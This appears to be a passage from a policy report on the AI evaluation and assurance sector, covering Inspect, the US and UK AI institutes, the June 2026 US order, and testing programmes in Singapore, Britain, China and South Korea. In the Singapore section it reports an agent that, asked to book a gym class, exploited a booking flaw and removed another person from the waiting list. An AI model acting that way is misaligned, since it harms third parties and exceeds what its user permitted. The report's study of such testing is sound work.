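The institute released Inspect in May 2024 under a licence that allows commercial use. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a "solver" that gives them to the model, along with any tools it may use, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. For the hospital's chatbot, the dataset might be 500 patient questions about painkillers, and the scorer might be a second model that applies a pharmacist's rules. A tester can run the same test on another model by changing one setting. The software also logs every exchange, so someone else can check the marking.

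This saves testers a lot of duplicated work. If ten firms each needed three engineers to build and maintain such software, they would together spend $12 million a year, at the $400,000 per person-year assumed earlier. Apollo adopted Inspect in 2024. METR later switched to it from its own software and built Hawk on top of it.

Inspect leaves the questions, the number of attempts, the token budget and the marking rules to each laboratory, and no standard appears to fix these choices for any particular test. In January 2026 CAISI published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, but such guidance recommends good practice, while an accreditation body needs requirements that a laboratory can pass or fail.

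The remaining steps are slow, and nobody has much reason to pay for them. The UK institute focuses on the dangers of advanced AI, so a dosing test for hospital chatbots is outside its main work. A testing firm that paid for a reference measurement and a standard would help its competitors as much as itself.

CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, praises the institute for publishing its methods through Inspect. The praise is fair for general tests, but the most sensitive ones, such as questions about making a biological weapon, have to stay private, so commercial testers can't download them.

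### Measurements that others can use

A new programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, could fill the gap in reference measurements. The programme, launched in July 2026, grades models on data available only through NIST (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

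A laboratory could use NIST's grades to check its own tests without seeing NIST's data. Suppose a model answers 70% of NIST's genomics questions correctly, but 88% of a laboratory's public questions of similar difficulty. The laboratory should suspect that the model was trained on the public questions. None of the first three subjects would help a laboratory that tests medical chatbots, though.

Public institutes can also compare many models over time, which is difficult for a firm that tests one client's model at a time. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A security firm can use the gap to estimate when criminals will be able to download models with abilities that only closed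 models have today.

Methods can come from companies too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of using or releasing models with chemistry skills. Scale supplies data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. Agencies may therefore judge Meta's models with a test from a company Meta partly owns, which is a reason for someone else to validate the benchmark before agencies rely on it.

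### Do different laboratories get the same result?

An international network of national AI institutes has run joint tests to see how far laboratories can agree. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched the network in 2024. Its first joint test was a pilot in November 2024 on one of Meta's Llama models.

The second exercise is the most informative about languages. Singapore led nine participants in testing two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about subjects such as privacy and violent crime, along with attempts to get round the models' safeguards. Both people and an AI model marked the answers.

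The safeguards varied by language and by type of harm, and tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. But the AI marker's reliability also varied, so a difference in scores might come from the marker. If 100 of 1,000 answers were dangerous in each language, and the marker caught 90% of them in English and 60% in Telugu, the laboratory would report 90 dangerous answers in English and 60 in Telugu. Telugu speakers would seem safer even though the risk was the same in both languages.

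The participants recommended adapting translations to local culture, testing the AI marker's instructions more thoroughly and giving human markers clearer guidelines. A commercial laboratory therefore needs more than an English test and machine translation. If many of the hospital's patients speak Telugu, the laboratory needs Telugu speakers to check at least a sample of the answers.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cyberattacks. The participants focused more on problems with testing methods than on the models' scores, because agents take many steps and laboratories can set up each step differently.

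These exercises identify what laboratories would have to agree on before they could reliably reproduce each other's results, but they don't show that laboratories can do so. The participants were government bodies that shared their materials and wanted to agree, so competing firms with private methods would probably differ more.

### Secure facilities, early access and trained people

Governments can test for some dangers that private firms can't. To judge whether a model gives useful advice on nuclear weapons, a tester has to know which answers are right, and much of that knowledge is classified. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration announced that they had developed a classifier, a program that separates dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic could use it in a commercial product without giving its staff access to classified information.

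CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide models with their safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability, the UK institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge its safety, according to CEPA. Within a week, the institute warned in a published evaluation that the model could break into critical infrastructure previously thought secure. A private security firm with no access to Mythos could use the warning to decide which of its clients' systems to test first.

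Early access can also lead directly to repairs. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. Commercial testers gain less from this kind of work, because neither the institute nor OpenAI can safely publish the details.

People take skills with them when they leave an institute. Conrad Stosz, who worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, was at the American institute before joining Transluce. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco. Others go to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. These few examples can't show how much of the institutes' training reaches independent testers.

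### The British and American institutes in late 2026

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Part of a government department | Part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Funding | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small team; $10 million would pay for 25 people at $400,000 each |
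| Role | Research and testing of advanced AI to inform governments | Industry's main contact in government for testing, research and best practice |
| Developers with agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | The same four, plus xAI |
| Power to compel testing | None | None |

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the extra £120 million will pay for testing, research and work on technical standards. The standards work could build on methods like those in Inspect. If the government spread the money evenly over four years, it would add £30 million a year, enough to pay for about 45 more technical staff at the institute's present ratio of money to staff.

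CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

But the institute has been unstable. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI director Chris Fall stepping down* reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

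ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI stopped publishing its research, which led members of Congress to ask questions in August. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

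In June the House science committee advanced a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation alone wouldn't provide any money, because Congress appropriates funds separately.

### Testing under the June 2026 order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives agencies outside the Commerce Department the leading role in reviewing frontier models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency must create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and they only have to consult Commerce, through NIST. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

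Developers can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. But developers may not feel entirely free to refuse the examination. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

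CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised the detailed framework in August but kept it private. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the list of trusted partners is also undisclosed.

The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but leaves out open ones, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This omission is serious if open models match the cyber abilities of closed ones within four to seven months, as the UK institute found. Anyone can test an open model after its release, but its developer can no longer withdraw it.

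Some secrecy is justified, partly because a developer could train its model to pass a published test. But Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* argues that the secrecy undermines public trust. The secrecy also hinders commercial testers, who can't repeat a classified test or compare their own results with it. The NSA could help by publishing the kinds of task it uses and letting a few laboratories with security clearance run them.

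The secrecy also makes misuse harder to detect. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026), warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic. He still called the order a step in the right direction.

British testing could suffer as well. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose early access to American models, and private testers everywhere would lose the evaluations it publishes.

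### Does public testing weaken private testing?

A developer that gets a free government test may decide not to pay for a private one. If a private cyber evaluation costs $600,000 and the developer can show customers a government report instead, the private firm has to offer something extra. Free software causes a similar problem for firms that sell testing tools.

There is little sign of this so far, since frontier specialists still get more requests than they can accept. National institutes test a few very capable models, mainly for threats to national security, so they don't compete for the hospital's business. Inspect also makes it cheaper to start a testing firm, because founders can spend their money on better tests.

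Competition for staff looks like a bigger problem. The field has only a few hundred full-time frontier assessors, so another 45 technical people at the UK institute would be a large addition. If most of them came from METR or Apollo, total testing capacity would barely grow, whereas hiring from developers or universities would add to it. The institute could also buy routine tests from private firms and keep its own staff for new methods and classified work.

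The institutes can easily lose staff to developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most US government workers, and senior researchers at least five times as much. If technical staff stayed two years on average, an institute with 100 would have to replace 50 a year.

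Some researchers accept lower pay for the freedom to choose problems and publish their work. Bradley told CEPA that the British institute succeeded because it had early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talented people. The institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories despite paying public salaries. But CAISI isn't publishing, so it can hardly attract researchers with the chance to publish.

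The third danger is that an institute will soften its findings to stay on good terms with developers. Neither institute can require developers to provide access to their models, so both have some of the same reasons as METR to please them. Public funding makes losing an agreement less threatening, but an institute with no unreleased models to test would struggle to justify its budget.

The UK institute's record is the best reply. CEPA reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and developers have kept giving it access. A Google public policy fellow wrote CEPA's article, and Google is one of those developers, but the institute's published evaluations support the general point. Those evaluations can't show whether the institute left out or toned down other findings.

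Other ties between government and developers are growing. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in free model use to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The laboratory is separate from the AI Security Institute, but ministers may be less willing to upset companies that support another of their projects. In September the institute's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her dual role should help test results reach ministers quickly, but it brings the testers closer to politics.

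OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June blueprint also proposes a federal law that would adopt the main state rules and then override state laws. A stronger federal tester would be useful, but it would be a poor replacement for the audits that Illinois can enforce if it depended on voluntary access.

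Brundage and colleagues say auditors must be free from political as well as commercial influence. A legal right to test models would reduce an institute's dependence on developers. To protect the institute from pressure by ministers, the law could also require it to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days, with redactions only for security and trade secrets.

### A federally funded American laboratory

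The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, proposes a National AI Laboratory (NAIL) that the Commerce Department would fund and an outside organisation would run. The United States already has many centres set up this way, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA. NAIL would study how to measure AI systems, develop benchmarks for international standards, look for security risks and advise on export controls.

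The main attraction of these centres is pay, because they can recruit outside the normal federal hiring rules. They can also do long-term research that a commercial tester can't bill to a client. Federal purchasing rules have long barred them from competing with private firms for ordinary government contracts, which should limit how much they displace private testers.

The proposal describes a prototype with dozens of staff, which would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and a full version. Its example for the full version is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person, which looks far too low for a laboratory that must compete with AI developers for staff and pay for large amounts of computing.

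A rival plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, gives a better idea of the cost. It would expand CAISI to between 80 and 150 technical staff for $67 million to $155 million a year, or roughly $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee, including computing, security and support staff. At those rates, $130 million would pay for about 130 to 155 technical staff.

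The expanded CAISI would also cost $155 million to $275 million to set up. It would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than frontier training uses, but they would have to sit in a facility that could keep out foreign intelligence services. Without such a facility, the government couldn't safely hold a frontier model's weights, which it would need for the deepest white-box tests on its own premises, and NAIL would face the same problem.

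Recent centres like NAIL have taken about 18 months to open after they were first announced, so if NAIL were announced in early 2027, it would open in the second half of 2028. Older centres have suffered from micromanagement, gradual expansion beyond their original purpose, and contract renewals without a proper look at the alternatives.

NAIL's proposed mission contains a conflict, because it would look for dangerous faults in American AI while also helping the Commerce Department promote American AI exports. If it found a serious weakness in a popular model during trade negotiations, the department would have a reason to delay the report. An outside operator would provide some protection, but the department would still control the budget.

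Higher pay wouldn't give NAIL access to unreleased models or the freedom to publish, and CAISI's recent history shows that both are problems. The prototype is still worth trying if its charter lets it publish without the department's approval and requires it to release its general testing tools. In the meantime, Congress should give CAISI more money, because CAISI already has agreements with developers. The prototype would help commercial testers most by first producing reference measurements, which private laboratories could use without access to unreleased models.

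## How countries try to build a testing sector

Britain and Singapore hope to turn AI safety research into an industry that sells tests at home and abroad. So far, they have made more progress in setting up programmes than in selling tests. Britain has committed most of a small fund to a public measurement centre, while Singapore introduces companies to testing firms and has begun to accredit those firms. China and South Korea use the law to create demand for testing.

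| Country | Main instrument | Money | Results so far | Missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Grants and a public measurement centre | £11 million fund; the centre's contract is worth £10.5 million | Centre set up in 2026; four earlier bias-testing projects finished | Customers |
| Singapore | Matching companies with testers, then accrediting the testers | Part-funding planned for some tests; accreditation is free | 30 applications tested by May 2026; five firms accredited in October | Recognition abroad |
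| China | Compulsory security assessment before launch | Companies pay | 302 services filed by the end of 2024 | Testers independent of the state |
| South Korea | Preference for verified AI in public purchasing | Support for small firms that seek verification | Law in force since January 2026 | Evidence that public buyers apply it |

### Britain's fund and measurement centre

The UK government announced the AI Assurance Innovation Fund in September 2025, arguing that investors had little market incentive to pay for new testing methods. Applications for the first grants were to open in spring 2026. The science department's statement to Parliament, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (DSIT, 2025), aimed the fund at the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy.

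Four months later, DSIT awarded one public body, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a contract worth almost as much as the whole fund. According to the official notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), NPL will receive £10.5 million before tax to run the centre from April 2026 to March 2030. The department held no competition, saying there was no reasonable alternative to NPL, which is Britain's national measurement institute. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that the centre is part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract comes out of that money, about £500,000 is left for other recipients.

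The government may have found more money since then, but at the end of July 2026, OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described the fund's spending in the future tense and listed no awards, so a start-up that planned to apply in the spring may well still be waiting. The invitation to the centre's launch on 10 November, NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, offered information about "future funding and support opportunities".

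Funding NPL is easier to defend than the delay, because the centre could supply the reference measurements that commercial testers lack. NPL plans to work on defining what a test measures, quantifying the uncertainty in the results, and helping companies try out new methods. If it published a reliable procedure for measuring how often a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, every laboratory could use it.

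The budget is the main limitation. £10.5 million over four years is about £2.6 million a year, or £330,000 a year for each of the eight sectors if NPL divides it evenly. That might pay for a few good procedures, but not for validated tests across the economy. For comparison, HM Treasury's October package includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity firms, on top of the £120 million for the AI Security Institute.

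Earlier grants produced tools but little evidence of a market. In 2024 the government gave more than £500,000 to four teams that developed ways to audit AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. Anyone can now use their work, but that doesn't show that anyone would pay for it. A separate Innovate UK competition, *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, now closed, offered up to £4.5 million for benchmarks and data.

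### Why British defence is a difficult customer

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) examines why defence and security bodies don't buy more AI testing, even though a faulty system can kill someone or cause a miscarriage of justice and many of these bodies lack the staff to do their own tests. The study draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers between August and October 2025, so it can explain how the obstacles work but not how much business testers lose because of them.

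Slow purchasing is one obstacle. Much of the money for autonomous systems in British defence will not arrive until 2027, and one interviewee warned that buying models the way the forces buy tanks would produce "one model a decade". A large contractor can wait, but a start-up with five testers on £100,000 each would spend £750,000 on salaries while an 18-month purchase went through. Many contracts are also short, and suppliers can't tell whether a pilot will lead to further work.

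Secrecy makes it hard for buyers and sellers to find each other. A police force that can't describe its needs to the whole market goes back to the same few companies that already have security clearance. Testers often can't see the training data or learn how the client will use the system. Some specialise in frontier AI, while the client needs help with much more ordinary software.

Buyers also struggle to tell good testers from bad ones, because nobody certifies testers. Many use their own staff instead, so new firms don't get the contracts they need to prove their competence. Some officials assume that any system the government has bought has already been tested, and see no need to pay for more testing.

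The intelligence agencies started using AI before there was much of a testing market, so they built their own teams. One of them, GCHQ, has publicly released Bailo, its software for tracking models and their documentation. The police asked NPL to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and NPL subcontracted a private company. This route is more promising for commercial testers because a small firm can get work without first persuading every police force that it is competent.

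One official told Karner and colleagues that government should set the criteria, have contractors and other outside firms test against them, and check the results. Requiring such tests could do more for testers than the innovation fund. If public bodies bought 200 significant AI systems a year and required a £50,000 outside test of each, testers would earn £10 million a year, nearly as much as the fund is meant to spend in total.

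### Singapore finds the customers first

Singapore began with companies that use AI. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's digital regulator, IMDA, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. By May it had matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The participants came from ten industries and from Singapore and eight other places.

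Each application in the exercise had to be in use or about to be, and the tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed it. The tester had to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it, and had to run technical tests instead of reviewing paperwork. The applications included an airport assistant, a tool for investigating money laundering and software that summarises medical reports.

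Most of the organisations worried about accuracy, rules specific to their industry, and harmful content. The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to look for harmful content in public applications. They usually had to write their own test data with help from people who knew the business. They often used AI models to mark the answers, but found that people had to check the marking.

The AI Verify Foundation wanted the pilot to lay the groundwork for a viable market. If, as the pilot suggested, every test needs new data and local experts, a foreign company with a standard benchmark can't easily take all the business, but a testing firm also can't grow quickly by selling the same test repeatedly. Participants complained about the cost. According to the foundation's *What's next?*, they also asked for standards that would let two testers examine the same system and reach the same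 result.

A permanent scheme followed in July 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* explains that the foundation makes introductions and gives advice, while the testers do the work and may charge for it. The foundation was also planning to cover part of the fee by paying the company that deploys the AI. This is a sensible way to subsidise testing, because the company still pays part of the fee itself and so has a reason to choose a tester that is worth the money. Testing in Singapore would be one of the criteria for funding.

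The programme tested 30 applications in 14 sectors between February 2025 and May 2026, according to Md Nur in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*. If that total includes the 17 from the pilot, as the dates suggest, only 13 were added in the following year. The sandbox accepts only cases that teach the foundation something new, so the slow pace doesn't necessarily mean that demand is weak. But the programme is far from a mass market, and at least some of the testers had worked for free.

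Participants publish their methods but not their results, so outsiders can't tell how many applications failed or whether the tests prevented any accidents. Keeping results private probably makes it easier to recruit companies, but it also means Singapore can't yet show a sceptical buyer what testing is worth.

### Singapore accredits its testers

Several testers in the pilot asked for an accreditation scheme, and Singapore announced one in May 2026. In October it accredited the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Staff of AIDX and Resaro had called for common standards or accreditation after the pilot.

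Britain had decided a year earlier that it was too soon to accredit such firms, partly because their services vary so much. Singapore dealt with this variety by recognising each firm only for particular kinds of test, so a firm that can test chatbots for false statements doesn't have to claim that it can also test robots. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that accreditation lasts one year. A short term suits a field in which methods change quickly.

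AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* has some weaknesses as a guide to the quality of testing firms. It requires applicants to commit to business activity in Singapore, which helps the local economy but does not show that a firm tests well. The foundation also introduces accredited firms to customers, so it has an interest in the success of the firms it judges. But it charges them no fees, which removes one reason to be lenient.

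Singapore is also moving into testing AI agents and machines. IMDA published a guide to testing agents in October, after several agents had acted in ways their owners didn't intend. One agent, asked to book a gym class, exploited a flaw in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. The guide tells testers to examine each step an agent takes, because a test of only the final result would have recorded the gym booking as a success. The engineering company ST Engineering plans to open a centre in 2027 to check the software in drones, humanoid robots and robotaxis.

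### China and South Korea create demand by law

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this requirement covers most public chatbots.

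A technical document from 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, sets numerical requirements for the assessment. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, ranging from subversion and discrimination to the theft of trade secrets. It must then test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and refuse no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate ones.

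These thresholds give testers a clear line between passing and failing, which their British and American counterparts mostly lack. But passing doesn't guarantee safety, since a chatbot that gave unacceptable answers to one question in 12 would probably pass the 90% test.

The provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, and officials can also question the model. State-linked bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology test models, while security companies and consultants help with question banks and filings. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services, 238 of them in 2024. If each new service had spent $30,000 on outside help, the market would have been worth about $7 million that year, so even a compulsory check can support only a fairly small industry.

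China's testers would also find this work hard to export. Much of it involves checking that chatbots avoid political content forbidden in China, and foreign customers have little use for that certification. They may also doubt that a state-linked tester would publish findings that embarrass the government or a favoured company.

South Korea applies gentler pressure. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, asks developers of "high-impact" AI to try to have it verified or certified, and tells public bodies to give preference to products that have been. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body, has certified the trustworthiness of AI products since 2023, so the country had a supplier before the law took effect. A preference in public purchasing could address the lack of customers that holds back British testers, as long as officials don't treat every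 certificate as equally good.

### Why recognition abroad matters

A certificate that only one country accepts is worth little to a company that sells in several. If Singapore, Britain and Germany each required their own $50,000 test, a vendor would pay $150,000 to sell a chatbot in all three. If the countries accepted one another's tests, an arrangement called mutual recognition, the vendor would pay $50,000 and could choose the best laboratory in any of the three.

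Recognition can come from accreditation bodies or from governments. National accreditation bodies, including Britain's UKAS, have signed international arrangements to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A hospital in Singapore can therefore have some confidence in a certifier that UKAS has accredited. But these arrangements don't oblige a regulator to accept the certifier's results. Governments usually need a treaty to create that obligation.

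Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets an assessor outside the EU do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the assessor meets equivalent requirements. Without those requirements, a vendor could go to whichever country supervised its assessors least.

Britain shows what a country loses without an agreement. British certifiers stopped being notified bodies after Brexit, and the 2020 trade deal did not restore their status. BSI kept its European business through a subsidiary in the Netherlands. The British company still earns money from this work, but it must employ staff there and answer to Dutch authorities. An agreement under Article 39 would help with AI in medical devices and with some face recognition. It would do little for hiring software, because makers may assess that software themselves.

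Singapore's tester accreditation has a similar problem. The AI Verify Foundation isn't the country's national accreditation body, and its scheme draws on IMDA's own guidelines. Foreign regulators don't have to accept the accreditation, although a foreign hospital can choose to trust it.

Singapore is trying to build its testing sector by writing the international rules. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes the standard as the first of its kind. Singapore also leads work on AI standards and conformity among South-East Asian countries. If other countries adopted a standard based on methods that Singaporean firms already use, those firms would have a head start. But international standards commonly take about three years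 to write, so accredited tests based on this one are unlikely before 2029.

### What a country without frontier developers can sell

Language is the most obvious speciality because an English test can miss weaknesses in other languages, as the AI institutes' joint tests showed. It is much easier for a firm in Nairobi than for one in San Francisco to find Kiswahili speakers who know local law and slang. Singapore has worked with the National University of Singapore and the industry benchmarking group MLCommons to build a Chinese-language safety benchmark (AI Verify Foundation).

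A small language may support only a small testing market. If companies launched 40 significant AI products a year in a language and paid $50,000 to test each one, the total would be $2 million. That might support 20 or 30 people in a country with modest salaries, but it wouldn't be a major export industry. The country might still want to pay for the tests, because its citizens will use the products whether or not anyone checks them.

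Expertise in an industry is easier to sell abroad. A firm that knows how to test anti-money-laundering software can sell to banks in many countries, though it has to adapt the tests to each country's rules. Singapore is well placed to develop this kind of expertise because it has a large financial sector, and Britain could do something similar with its banks and the National Health Service. The pilot supports this approach because its testers depended heavily on people who understood the business.

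Testing at secure facilities is harder to sell abroad. The defence company QinetiQ runs tests at 16 British military sites, and few foreign competitors could offer anything similar. But an allied government may not want to send its most sensitive systems abroad, and Britain may not want foreign engineers in its facilities. ST Engineering's centre could find more foreign customers, because it will check commercial robots and vehicles and can examine finished software without the maker's source code.

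Countries with very little testing capacity may do better to start with simpler measures. Partnership on AI's *Closing the assurance divide* (2026) advises them to work out which existing tools need local adaptation and which new ones they must build, and to begin with high-impact uses. It also recommends an easy early step called organisational assurance, which means checking how a company manages AI. An auditor can do much of this work without expensive computing or access to a frontier model, but these checks won't show whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in the local language.

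### Does the export argument hold up?

*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) suggests that British companies could earn about £18 billion a year from AI assurance technology by 2030. It takes a forecast that the world market will reach $276 billion and assumes that Britain wins 8.5% of it, the same as its share of the cybersecurity market in 2022. The calculation uses no data on sales of AI tests. The government's figure of £18.8 billion is similar only by coincidence, since it measures value added in 2035.

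For the world forecast to come true, the market would have to more than double every year for seven years, from $1.6 billion in 2023. The forecast also includes tools for aligning AI, protecting hardware and labelling AI-generated content, most of which have little to do with outside testing. Independent testers might therefore earn only a small part of the total, even if the forecast is right.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways recognised that demand is weak and that firms don't know what future laws will require. They recommended a timetable for compulsory standards and £50 million for prizes and other payments that depend on results. Britain has adopted neither on that scale, so its slow progress isn't a fair test of their plan. But some of their evidence of British strength is thin. For example, they cite Deloitte's purchase of the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, which was an American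 company.

A newer proposal would have Britain specialise in technology for checking whether countries and companies keep agreements about AI. For example, inspectors might need to confirm that a data centre is running an existing model and not secretly training a new one. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton estimates that only about 15 engineers in the world work on this full-time, and that a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. Milton discloses that he runs a company that develops such technology.

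Having few competitors is a good reason to start early, and the research could help make an agreement possible. But having few competitors is weaker evidence of an export market, because the main customers would be governments that have not yet agreed on anything to check. Public money for this research is therefore easier to justify as a contribution to security than as a way to create jobs.

Milton also points to Faculty, a British AI company that had worked with the AI Security Institute and that Accenture bought for about $1 billion in January 2026. The sale shows that British AI expertise can be very valuable, but Faculty did much more than test AI. Its new owner is also a foreign multinational, so later profits may go abroad even if the jobs stay.

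The kind of testing a country hopes to sell also affects where firms settle. Frontier evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are moving closer to developers because they need access to unreleased models and confidential records. Certifiers need legal standing in the market their clients want to enter, which is why BSI has a Dutch subsidiary. Testers of ordinary applications can often work remotely, but they still need people who know the customer's language and industry.

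London is unusual because it has both a leading developer, Google DeepMind, and a government institute that tests unreleased models. Some of the institute's staff may later join or start British firms. Few other countries could copy this arrangement. A country without a frontier developer would probably gain more by requiring tests of the AI that its hospitals, banks and government offices buy. Local firms could win that work now and later show foreign customers their track record.
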